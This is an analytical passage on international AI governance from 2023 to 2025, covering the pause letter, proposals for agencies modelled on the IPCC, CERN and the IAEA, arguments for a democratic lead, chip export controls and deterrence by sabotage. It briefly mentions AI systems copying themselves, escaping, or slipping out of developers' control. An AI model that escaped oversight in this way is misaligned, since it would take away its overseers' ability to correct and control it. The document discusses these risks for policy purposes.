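A state-led race should leave traces, even if the government tried to hide it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he inferred that they were working on a bomb. A similar sign in China would be if leading researchers stopped publishing and companies that had released their models openly kept new ones secret. Rendall and colleagues had not yet seen secrecy on that scale. They also doubt that the United States has been racing consistently, because its government let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

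The most informative signs would be measures that require large sacrifices, because a government has little to gain from them unless it is serious. It might merge rival laboratories, exempt them from rules that apply to other companies, or protect their data centres like military bases. Smaller measures are ambiguous. China's reported warnings to AI leaders about travelling to the United States could protect a secret national project, but they could equally protect trade secrets or keep executives from being arrested abroad. It would be much harder to find an innocent explanation if Beijing took most of the country's best chips away from paying customers and gave them to one closed project.

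## Calls for international AI institutions in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that passed many professional exams, on 14 March 2023. Over the next eight months, the heads of leading AI companies warned that AI could cause human extinction and proposed international bodies to study, test or restrict it. Governments held a summit and set up testing institutes, and the United States and China began talks, but governments did not create an inspectorate.

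### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Eight days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar conference, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. OpenAI had recently written that developers might at some point need to get independent reviews and limit the growth of computing power, and the signatories said that point had arrived.

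Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, and three DeepMind researchers signed the letter, according to The Decoder. The institute eventually counted more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", but Fortune (2023) pointed out that they did not explain how to verify it. They also wanted new regulators and a system for tracking large pools of computing power, but did not propose an international body.

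No leading laboratory announced a pause. In April, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing the company's plans and made no commitment. Elon Musk had incorporated a competing company, xAI, in the same month he signed the open letter calling for a pause.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit directed by Dan Hendrycks, published *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Leading scientists in China also signed, according to The Decoder's *Existential risk*. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the release, noted that Meta's executives did not sign.

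The AI extinction statement proposed no policy, such as a pause, treaty or agency, so people who disagreed about policy could all sign it. Hendrycks himself called for global action in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, citing cooperation on nuclear war as a precedent. Hassabis later said he would have liked a sentence about AI's benefits, but he thought credible people needed to oppose the idea that there was no risk.

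### What OpenAI asked for

Altman had described his preferred policy to a Senate subcommittee two weeks earlier, on 16 May. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he wanted a new American agency to license any AI project above a certain capability level and revoke the licences of developers that broke the rules. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent auditors would check the results. He said he wanted licences because of what future systems might do, especially as developers approached AGI, not because of existing models.

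Senator Dick Durbin asked how an American agency could deal with AI from abroad. Altman replied that the United States should act first but that "we do need something global", and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. He thought a global standard was workable because the United States had power over the companies and the supply of chips. When Senator Lindsey Graham raised China, Altman said the answer "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", as long as some controls had global effect.

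Altman's call for cooperation relied partly on American dominance. He wanted to use the chip supply to bring other countries into a common system, and the Commerce Department had used that same supply against China seven months earlier. He also told the senators that AI had to develop in line with democratic values and that "US leadership is critical". His later support for a coalition of democracies therefore changed the emphasis of his position more than its content.

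Six days later, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out a more ambitious plan in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They expected that the world would eventually need an international authority to oversee every project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system and how they secured it. Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries would then make them law. Projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit, and each country would decide for itself on questions such as what an AI may say.

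They also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could create one project for many existing developers to join, or everyone could agree to limit how much capability at the frontier grew each year. The limit would affect competitors unequally. Suppose the largest training run normally uses four times as much computing power each year, and an agreement allows only a doubling. After three years, the largest run would be 8 times its original size instead of 64. A follower that started with a quarter of the leader's computing power could keep quadrupling until it reached the limit, and would catch up in two years. A company or country that wanted to stay ahead would have good reason to refuse the agreement.

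OpenAI did not propose a figure for the limit or a unit for measuring capability. Computing power is easier to measure, but limiting it would not stop better algorithms from increasing capability. Altman and his co-founders rejected a permanent halt because they thought it would require something like global surveillance and might still fail.

### The scientific panel and the joint laboratory

Other company leaders proposed starting with less intrusive institutions. In an October interview with The Guardian, Hassabis suggested that governments begin with a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), then create a joint research centre on AI safety, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN. "Maybe", one day, they would add an equivalent of the IAEA to audit systems. He thought AGI was still a long way off and warned that none of these institutions was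 "directly applicable" to AI.

That month, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, called for the panel alone. Their article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), proposed that the panel report regularly on what AI systems could do, who was deploying them and how they might develop over the next three years. The panel would do no primary research and recommend no policies. It would rely on companies to share information, and use public sources where they refused.

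A fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), had seven authors, including Amodei and Jason Matheny, another former member of Schmidt's commission. They wanted the panel to avoid "acquiring regulatory or policymaking authority" and to protect companies' intellectual property. They hoped it would make later cooperation easier, but it could not have stopped a dangerous project or entered a laboratory.

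Suleyman had gone further in August in *The AI power paradox*, an essay written with the political scientist Ian Bremmer. It proposed three overlapping sets of institutions, including one to prevent an all-out arms race between governments. GZERO Media's *Making rules for AI before it's too late* compared that part of the plan to arms control, with monitoring and verification between countries such as the United States and China. The October panel corresponded only to the part of the plan for establishing facts.

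### How the three models differ

Proposals for "an IPCC", "a CERN" or "an IAEA" for AI can sound interchangeable, but the bodies they copy have very different powers.

| Existing body | What it does | Its power over countries | Version proposed for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Reviews published climate research | None | Suleyman and Schmidt's panel; Hassabis's starting point |
| CERN | Runs shared research facilities | None over research elsewhere | Hassabis's joint research on AI safety |
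| IAEA | Inspects nuclear materials and facilities under agreements with states | Can report violations, but cannot force its way in | OpenAI's authority; Hassabis's possible auditor |

The IPCC is less independent of politics than Suleyman and Schmidt's description of their panel might suggest. Scientists write its reports, but government delegates approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. This slows the work and weakens some conclusions, but makes it harder for governments to disown the findings later. The IPCC can also draw on a large body of public research. Trager (2024) warned in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that a similar commission would face serious scientific difficulties because researchers had published so little on advanced AI.

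CERN's members share the cost of machines that few could afford alone. Trager described a similar AI safety project that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models to work on reducing the risks. Companies would have to open their models to outsiders, a problem CERN never had because particle collisions are not a commercial product. Hassabis wanted this laboratory to study safety. If it also built the most capable systems, it would be closer to the joint project that Bostrom had discussed in 2014, with the same problems of security and management.

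A larger problem with the IAEA comparison is that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. Only countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, to show that they are not building any. An AI agency with the same exemption could not require inspections in the two countries with the most advanced AI. OpenAI was therefore asking for an authority with more power over the leading states than the IAEA has, and it did not explain why they would agree.

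### What governments agreed

The British government invited countries and companies to an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the opening day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*). The declaration said that developers of the most powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but it only encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing the dangers.

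China's signature showed that it was willing to discuss these dangers with Western governments. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing would have accepted inspections, since the declaration required none. China was also not among the governments that agreed the next day to work with companies on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the United States, Britain, eight other countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

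Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the summit. These institutes test models, sometimes before release, but mostly through voluntary agreements with companies, and they cannot license a model or block its release. Other countries created similar bodies, and in November 2024 ten members, including the European Union but not China, launched an international network in San Francisco.

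The scientific panel made the most progress. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced an international advisory panel after Bletchley. Bengio led a group of experts that published an interim report in May 2024 and a full report in January 2025. The United Nations established its own scientific panel in August 2025. Governments were much more willing to fund a shared assessment than a body that might restrict them.

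Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Giving AI that control would be one of the worst imaginable uses of the technology, and neither leader had much to gain from it. But they did not say how either country could check the other's command systems, and they left room for AI to supply warnings and advice that a president might act on within minutes. Two years later, the pledge that Scott Bessent reported from Shenzhen extended the principle to other military decisions.

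None of these agreements limited the size of a training run, the capability of a model, the number of chips a country could use or the release of a dangerous system. National rules did slightly more. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations but did not cap them, and Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The firmest international limits were still the export controls that the United States had imposed on China. The Commerce Department tightened them two weeks before the Bletchley summit to cover the A800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits.

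### Whether the calls served the companies

Durbin remarked at Altman's hearing that large companies seldom ask Congress to regulate them, and critics doubted the motives of those that did. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the extinction warning was a marketing ploy, since calling a product dangerous enough to end civilisation also advertises its power. Licences could also protect established companies, which can afford lawyers and audits more easily than start-ups can. The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He compared executives who sought regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition because it removed their legal competitors.

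OpenAI's plan would have exempted smaller projects and placed the heaviest burdens on OpenAI itself. Limiting growth at the frontier would also have helped other developers catch up. Hinton had left Google in May, and neither he nor Bengio had a large AI company to protect. These facts count against the idea that the warnings were only a commercial tactic. They do not rule out mixed motives, because a company could support a distant international authority while resisting a law that would affect it sooner. In June, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act.

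### Whether anyone could inspect software

Inspectors would have difficulty telling civilian AI from military AI, and someone can copy a trained model to a storage device in minutes. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that regards AI as a general-purpose technology, later called it a category error to count and cap AI as arms control does with weapons. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) rejected AI arms control agreements more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*.

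OpenAI proposed tracking computing power and energy use. Training the most advanced models requires thousands of specialised chips, and large data centres are hard to hide, so inspection is more plausible before and during training than afterwards. But algorithms improve, and if they halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year, an inspection threshold would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within three years to cover the same capability. Inspectors would then have to monitor more and more data centres, most of them doing harmless work.

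Even when materials can be counted, a country can refuse to cooperate. Quartz noted that North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors and left the agency in 1994. The agency's director general said in 2019 that tight budgets and more accessible nuclear technology had made inspections harder. Supporters can reply that an inspection agency is useful even if it only warns other countries in time to respond. Whether the warning would come in time depends on how long a country would need to turn a hidden project into a decisive advantage, and faster AI progress would shorten the warning.

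A panel with no power to inspect avoids most of these problems, but it also had opponents. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, described the climate panel's reports as "supposedly authoritative". That doubt is more reasonable for AI than for climate, because an AI panel would have little published research to review, but governments would still have to make decisions without one.

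### Whether China would win

In the same essay, Andreessen argued that the greatest risk of AI was that China, rather than the West, would achieve global dominance. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to use AI for authoritarian control at home and to spread that model abroad. He therefore wanted American companies to build AI as fast as possible, and adopted Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy: "We win, they lose." He also dismissed the idea that AI would decide to kill people as a misunderstanding of what software is.

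If Andreessen is right about the technology, a pause gives up a lead without improving safety. But if a superintelligence might escape everyone's control, an American victory would not remove the danger, and China would have its own reasons to want limits. An inspectorate that included China would also address Andreessen's fear better than rules that applied only to American companies. He still had a strong objection to Altman's proposal that the United States act first, because if China never followed, the United States would have slowed down alone. The Bletchley Declaration did not settle the matter, because signing it required neither country to give anything up.

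### Who stopped asking for an inspectorate

Amodei and Schmidt did not call for an inspectorate in 2023, so they did not drop such a demand later. The panel they jointly proposed that October was to have no regulatory powers. When Amodei testified to the Senate in July 2023, he asked for American testing and auditing of new models and for a secure supply of chips. His entente strategy of October 2024 put much more weight on a democratic lead, but he had not previously campaigned for an IAEA for AI. Suleyman supported monitoring between governments in August 2023, then joined the proposal for the narrower panel within two months.

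In 2023 Hassabis placed an inspectorate last in his sequence of proposed institutions and attached a "maybe" to it, so he was not treating it as urgent. In early 2025 he was still recommending a CERN for AGI, alongside a body like the IAEA to monitor unsafe projects.

Altman's position changed the most. In May 2024, a year after his testimony, he still wanted an international agency to test the most powerful systems. That July, he wrote in *The Washington Post* that an IAEA for AI was "just one potential model" and argued mainly for a coalition led by the United States. On 8 May 2025, he told senators that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous" for the American lead. Two years earlier he had asked for a licensing agency, a contrast that Fortune (2025) pointed out. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, he again said that the world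 might need something like the IAEA.

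## The case for a democratic lead, 2024

In 2024, four writers argued that democracies should build very powerful AI before autocracies do and use their lead to set the rules for everyone. Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June. In July, Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had helped design the windfall clause, proposed a club of states called "Chips for Peace". Sam Altman wrote in *The Washington Post* the same month about a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI. In October, Dario Amodei described his entente strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He noted that "entente strategy" was also the title of a forthcoming paper from the think tank RAND, which set out roughly the same plan.

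Their shared argument is that very powerful AI is near, and that whoever gets it first may be able to turn a short lead into a lasting one. In their view, an autocracy would use that lead to dominate other countries and make its own rule permanent. They argue that democracies can stay ahead because democracies control the supply of advanced chips, provided they also stop spies from stealing their work. Democracies can then, on this view, offer rivals a share of the benefits in return for accepting common rules.

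| | Lead needed | Offer to rivals | Role of government | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | About two years | Non-interference and shared benefits, once the United States is clearly winning | Directs a national project | Part of the lead, perhaps six months |
| Altman | No length given | Continued dialogue with China about norms | Supports companies with security, infrastructure and trade policy | None specified |
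| O'Keefe | Control of the chip supply | Membership for most states that follow the rules; China's place left open | Regulates private developers and controls exports | No set period, but safety tests before release |
| Amodei | A clear advantage, even a temporary one | The same benefits as everyone else, for giving up the competition | Works closely with private companies | None specified |

### The role of government

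Aschenbrenner gave government the largest role. In *The Project*, one of the essays, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would more or less "voluntarily" merge, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would find trillions of dollars for chips and power. He expected the government's relationship with the laboratories to resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing, though he did not rule out nationalisation. He thought that a private company could not keep out Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should have sole command of what would be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon in the world.

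Altman wanted much less from the state. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) listed his four steps as better security, more infrastructure, a commercial diplomacy policy and new global norms. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described a general undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

O'Keefe's plan would fit badly with Aschenbrenner's. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), O'Keefe wrote that his plan would probably work best if private companies did most of the development, because states may find it harder to regulate their own projects than someone else's. If governments ran the development themselves, as Aschenbrenner expected, member states would have to inspect one another's most important defence programmes.

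Aschenbrenner presented the government project mainly as a forecast, and critics attacked it as one. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a forum essay, accepts his premises about the technology but disputes that they lead to a state takeover. *Against Aschenbrenner* also argues that his framing of AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. It draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to eliminate plausible existential threats in the 20th century because they tended to treat them as problems of national defence instead of dangers to humanity. Aschenbrenner could reply that officials would notice the military uses of superintelligence without his help. He may be right, but his essays could still affect how soon they noticed and which response they considered first.

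### How near very powerful AI is

Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" (quoted in BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*) and expected vastly superhuman systems about a year later. Amodei thought "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He defined it as a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. O'Keefe made no such forecast. He wrote that the seriousness of the risks would become clear over time, but that there was already enough cause for concern to start planning.

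An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, disputed the 2027 date for AGI. Its author argued that if AGI were a decade away, researchers would have time to improve safety and governments would have time to build trust, so desperate measures to win by 2027 would be unnecessary.

A later date for AGI would also weaken the plan for a reason separate from the Lawfare article's safety argument. The coalition's main advantage is its control of advanced chips, and China is trying to build an independent chip industry. China has little time to catch up if AGI arrives in 2027, but by 2040 it may no longer need the coalition's chips. Export controls are therefore most useful if AGI arrives soon, and people who expect it later have to explain what else would keep democracies ahead.

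### Whether a lead would last

Aschenbrenner based his military argument on the Gulf War of 1991. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he put the American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He expected superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that speed, a two-year lead in AI would equal at least 20 years of ordinary progress, roughly the advantage the coalition had over Iraq. He also thought it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI systems improved themselves quickly enough.

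The example of Iraq supports a narrower conclusion than Aschenbrenner drew from it, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. He argued that superintelligence would probably defeat nuclear weapons too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. James Fearon's objections about decoys, smuggled bombs and plans that nobody can rehearse apply directly to these methods. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner of the race could dominate the losers completely, and conclude that the expected benefits of racing may be smaller than its advocates believe.

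Amodei was less sure of the mechanism. In a footnote to his October essay, he wrote that AI would probably help build better AI, but with a smaller effect than people might imagine, because physical experiments, missing data and human institutions would increasingly limit what extra intelligence could achieve. Yet he hoped that democracies might turn their superiority into a "durable advantage" and bring about an "eternal 1991", a world in which they keep the upper hand. The limits in his footnote would slow a leader as well as a follower, which makes a permanent lead harder to explain.

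If a lead in AI would be as decisive as Aschenbrenner thought, his plan faces the objection in *The Manhattan Trap* that rivals would have strong reasons to stop anyone from gaining one. Aschenbrenner himself expected the incentive for first strikes to be "tremendous", at least initially, and wanted to offer China a deal partly to avoid a last-ditch attempt at sabotage. Someone who expects a lead to be less decisive can worry less about such an attack, but also has less reason to race.

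### Who would misuse it

Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would end this dependence. Millions of obedient robots could police a country, AI systems could examine each citizen for dissent, and near-perfect lie detectors could expose any disloyalty. A dictator with such tools might never lose power. Amodei thought AI would probably make propaganda and surveillance much more effective, and he saw no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy by itself. According to Ma, Altman warned that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI could force companies to hand over users' data and could build new cyberweapons.

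Aschenbrenner wrote that he did not know what the right values were, and that he trusted democracy because it allows people to experiment and correct their mistakes. But his argument about robots also applies to elected leaders, because an army of perfectly obedient machines would have no generals to refuse illegal orders. When he explained why the American government should control superintelligence, Aschenbrenner listed such generals among the checks that have kept that government's power within bounds.

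A critic in Current Affairs, an American left-wing magazine, later accused Amodei of dividing the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies, when the American military was itself dangerous and under the command of a reckless president. The case for a democratic lead requires only that autocracies be worse than democracies, not that democracies be harmless. That is a reasonable belief about China and the United States as they are now, but it is less reassuring as a guide to a state with superintelligence, given the risk of a sudden coup.

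### Whether a coalition could stay ahead

O'Keefe relied on the concentration of the chip industry to enforce the rules, since states that broke them would lose access to the hardware. He noted that the United States and democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. TSMC, in Taiwan, made 90% of advanced AI chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, was the only source of the machines needed to make them. He also wanted security standards to stop anyone stealing model weights, and suggested, more tentatively, that mechanisms built into chips might prevent buyers from using them for certain dangerous purposes.

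Aschenbrenner had less faith in chip controls, although he called them "incredibly prescient". China could already make chips at 7 nanometres, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that China's equivalents gave a third to a half as much performance for the money. He did not expect the extra expense to stop China. By his figures, making a chip accounts for less than 20% of what Nvidia charges for it, and chips account for 50% to 60% of the cost of a data centre. If Chinese manufacturing costs were three times as high and everything else stayed the same, the cost of a data centre would rise by less than a quarter. China could also supply the power, having built roughly as much new generating capacity in a decade as the United States has altogether.

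Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to have better algorithms, an advantage perhaps equivalent to a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he thought Chinese agents could easily steal the algorithms or copy a finished system. Because a theft could erase years of advantage in a day, he considered protecting the laboratories at least as urgent as controlling exports.

Even a government project would be hard to secure. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an analysis of how such an effort might fail, warns that foreign powers have probably penetrated the laboratories already and that existing supply chains could bring hidden Chinese components into their data centres. Moving production to the United States would take years. If superintelligence is only two or three years away, the coalition may have to choose between a secure project and a fast one.

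### Time for safety

Holders of this view most often answer warnings about racing by saying that a lead gives developers time for safety. Aschenbrenner thought that developers might have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, or spend much of their computing power on safety research. Developers with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead after a six-month pause, but those with a two-month lead would fall four months behind, so they would probably not pause. This is the strongest part of the argument under the 2013 race model, in which a leader who is far enough ahead can take every safety precaution without losing the race.

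Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, denied that the winner would control the resulting AGI. His October 2024 essay, subtitled *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the strategy a "hopium" war. He argued that developers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the contest was a suicide race in which both sides would lose if either finished. In his view, the entente would go against even America's own national security interests. He favoured AI tools built for particular purposes, under safety standards that each country would have its own reasons to impose.

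Aschenbrenner agreed that control was unsolved, but he thought researchers could solve it. So the two men disagreed mainly about how much a year or two of extra work would achieve. If solving the problem takes another decade, a two-year lead is too short, and racing to get it would bring the danger closer. If it takes six months, the lead could save everyone. No one has a reliable estimate, so it is hard to justify confidence in either position.

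Even a sufficient lead has to last until the leader wants to use it. Aschenbrenner imagined officials considering a three-month delay because their safety tests look ambiguous, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the system and is racing ahead. He used the scene to show why a government should be in charge. It also illustrates how the plan could fail, because the officials would have raced to gain time for a pause and then found that pausing was too risky. They would then need an agreement with China after years of trying to defeat it.

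Altman and Amodei did not say how much of a lead they would use for safety. The Center for AI Policy (2024), in *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power*, complained that Altman's agenda contained no concrete safety proposals. The centre campaigns for stricter laws, but it is right about this omission. Gaining time for safety is a reason to want a lead only if the leader intends to use the time that way, and a company or government that promises no particular pause can postpone pausing indefinitely.

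### The bargain with rivals

Aschenbrenner considered a safety treaty "fanciful" before the AI race was won. He contrasted it with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their arsenals but each kept thousands of weapons. Cheating would have gained either side little, because a few hundred extra missiles would not have protected it from retaliation. If a lead of months in AI is decisive, however, a government that secretly restarts its programme could win before the others respond, so a treaty would be most fragile when the technology mattered most. He wanted a coalition with overwhelming power to enforce the rules instead, and to offer China a deal only once China knew it could not win.

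Katzke and Futerman think each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, so they would focus on making cheating easy to detect. Their plan depends on inspectors finding a secret project in time. Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to wait quietly for an offer of non-interference and then to believe it, even though it would come from a country that could disarm China.

Aschenbrenner used American nuclear policy as his precedent. The United States offered help with peaceful nuclear energy in exchange for promises not to build weapons, and backed the arrangement with its military power. Amodei and O'Keefe also referred to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal. But the history is discouraging for a plan to persuade the main rival to stop. The United States offered to put atomic energy under international control in 1946, when only it had the bomb, and the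 Soviet Union refused. By 1953 the Soviet Union had tested its own weapons, and in 1968 it joined the United States in sponsoring the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let both countries keep their weapons. The precedent shows that leading powers can discourage smaller countries from joining a race, which is useful but much less than Aschenbrenner's plan requires.

Amodei proposed starting with those other countries. His coalition would use military superiority as the stick and shared benefits as the carrot to win over more and more of the world, until its worst adversaries were isolated and better off accepting the same terms. He admitted that balancing the carrot and the stick would take "extraordinarily wise decisions".

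O'Keefe's offer was the most detailed. Richer members would have to share the gains through subsidised access to AI systems, help in adapting them, computing capacity or cash, and the likely recipients would help design the programme from the beginning. He saw a risk that a country could accept chips and model weights, leave the agreement, and use them to compete. Cash and supervised access are safer for the richer members but leave recipients dependent on those members, which some may resent.

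Unlike Aschenbrenner, O'Keefe wanted to seek a deal before anyone had won the race to superintelligence. He thought the coalition already had some leverage because it could exclude countries from the chip supply, and he saw signs that China was open to preventing a catastrophe. He accepted that nobody yet knew whether inspectors could verify how well-resourced states used their chips. His version best answers the objection that a treaty would fail without leverage. That leverage will shrink as China learns to make its own chips, which favours making an offer early.

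### The Manhattan Project recommendation

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" government programme to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the commission's top recommendation. It did not give a budget, but it proposed that the government sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give the suppliers top priority in defence procurement.

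*America's Superintelligence Project* credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of such a project into the mainstream. The commission's version, like his, called for a race and a large role for the state. But it did not reserve any part of the lead for safety or include an eventual offer to China, both of which he considered essential for surviving the race.

The commission's annual report gave little direct evidence that Beijing had decided to reach AGI first. It described China's investment in AI, the progress of Chinese companies and the Chinese army's interest in the technology, all of which could justify concern about military competition. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". His claim may have been sincere, but he had a professional interest in defence technology. A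 crash programme needs stronger evidence than this, because it could provoke the race it was meant to win.

### DeepSeek and the case for chip controls

Two months later, DeepSeek's results challenged the argument. The company had reported in December that it trained a model at about the level of GPT-4 for $5.6 million, and in January its cheap reasoning model, R1, helped send technology shares down, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). If Chinese engineers could build such models with so little computing power, chip controls might not keep democracies ahead. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently, while *DeepSeek's Lesson* called for smarter controls.

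Amodei replied within days, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), that the controls now mattered even more. He disputed the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. His company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and he judged DeepSeek's model close to American ones that were seven to ten months older. He also argued that cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on more capable systems. If engineers everywhere learn to do twice as much with each chip, a country with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective computing power. This reply does not refute Brookings' point about incentives, since Chinese engineers may find improvements faster if they have to. But to make up for having fewer chips, they would need to keep finding improvements that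 their American competitors could not copy.

Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, the world would be "bipolar", with both the United States and China holding such systems, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes him adding that AI which helps to build smarter AI might turn this temporary lead into a lasting one. In October he had expected that effect to be smaller than people imagined. He now called it only a possibility but gave it a larger place in his argument.

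The offer to rivals had become less prominent. Amodei wrote in a footnote that he did not want to deny China the scientific and medical benefits of AI, only military dominance, but most of the essay was about keeping chips from China. In July 2026 he still wanted tighter chip controls, and also wanted mandatory safety testing, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

A reader who reposted extracts on the forum LessWrong under the same title, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objected that China and several other countries could steal the first such systems almost immediately. The reader acknowledged that a thief might lack the computing power to run enough copies to compete. Chip controls would then still help after a theft, but the lead would be in the number of copies running, and China could use its stolen copy to start automating its own research.

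By Amodei's estimate, the gap was seven to ten months, which left much less time for safety work than the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner considered healthy. If the leading American laboratory had stopped for the six months he thought might be necessary, it would have resumed work only one to four months ahead of DeepSeek, and behind any American competitor that had carried on.

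## Deterrence by threat of sabotage, 2025

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to get through the period when rivals might attack its AI projects quickly. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of such attacks to deter anyone from seeking dominance. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt had chaired the commission that told the United States in 2021 that it had to win, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied data for training AI systems.

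*Superintelligence Strategy* opposed the Manhattan Project for AGI that a congressional advisory commission had recommended four months earlier, on the grounds that China was unlikely to wait quietly for it to succeed. The paper also expressed little confidence in treaties that relied on trust. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explained that wary rivals would probably not accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

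### How the threat would work

The three called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Suppose American laboratories are close to handing all their AI research over to AI systems, and Chinese officials think this could produce a superintelligence within months. If the Americans controlled it, they might develop weapons that left China defenceless. If they lost control of it, China would be in danger too. China therefore has a reason to sabotage the project either way, and it could do so because the project depends on a few enormous data centres, a fragile supply of chips and laboratories with weak security. American officials expect this sabotage to stop the project before it succeeds, so they don't start it. If China were ahead, the threat of American sabotage would restrain it in the same way.

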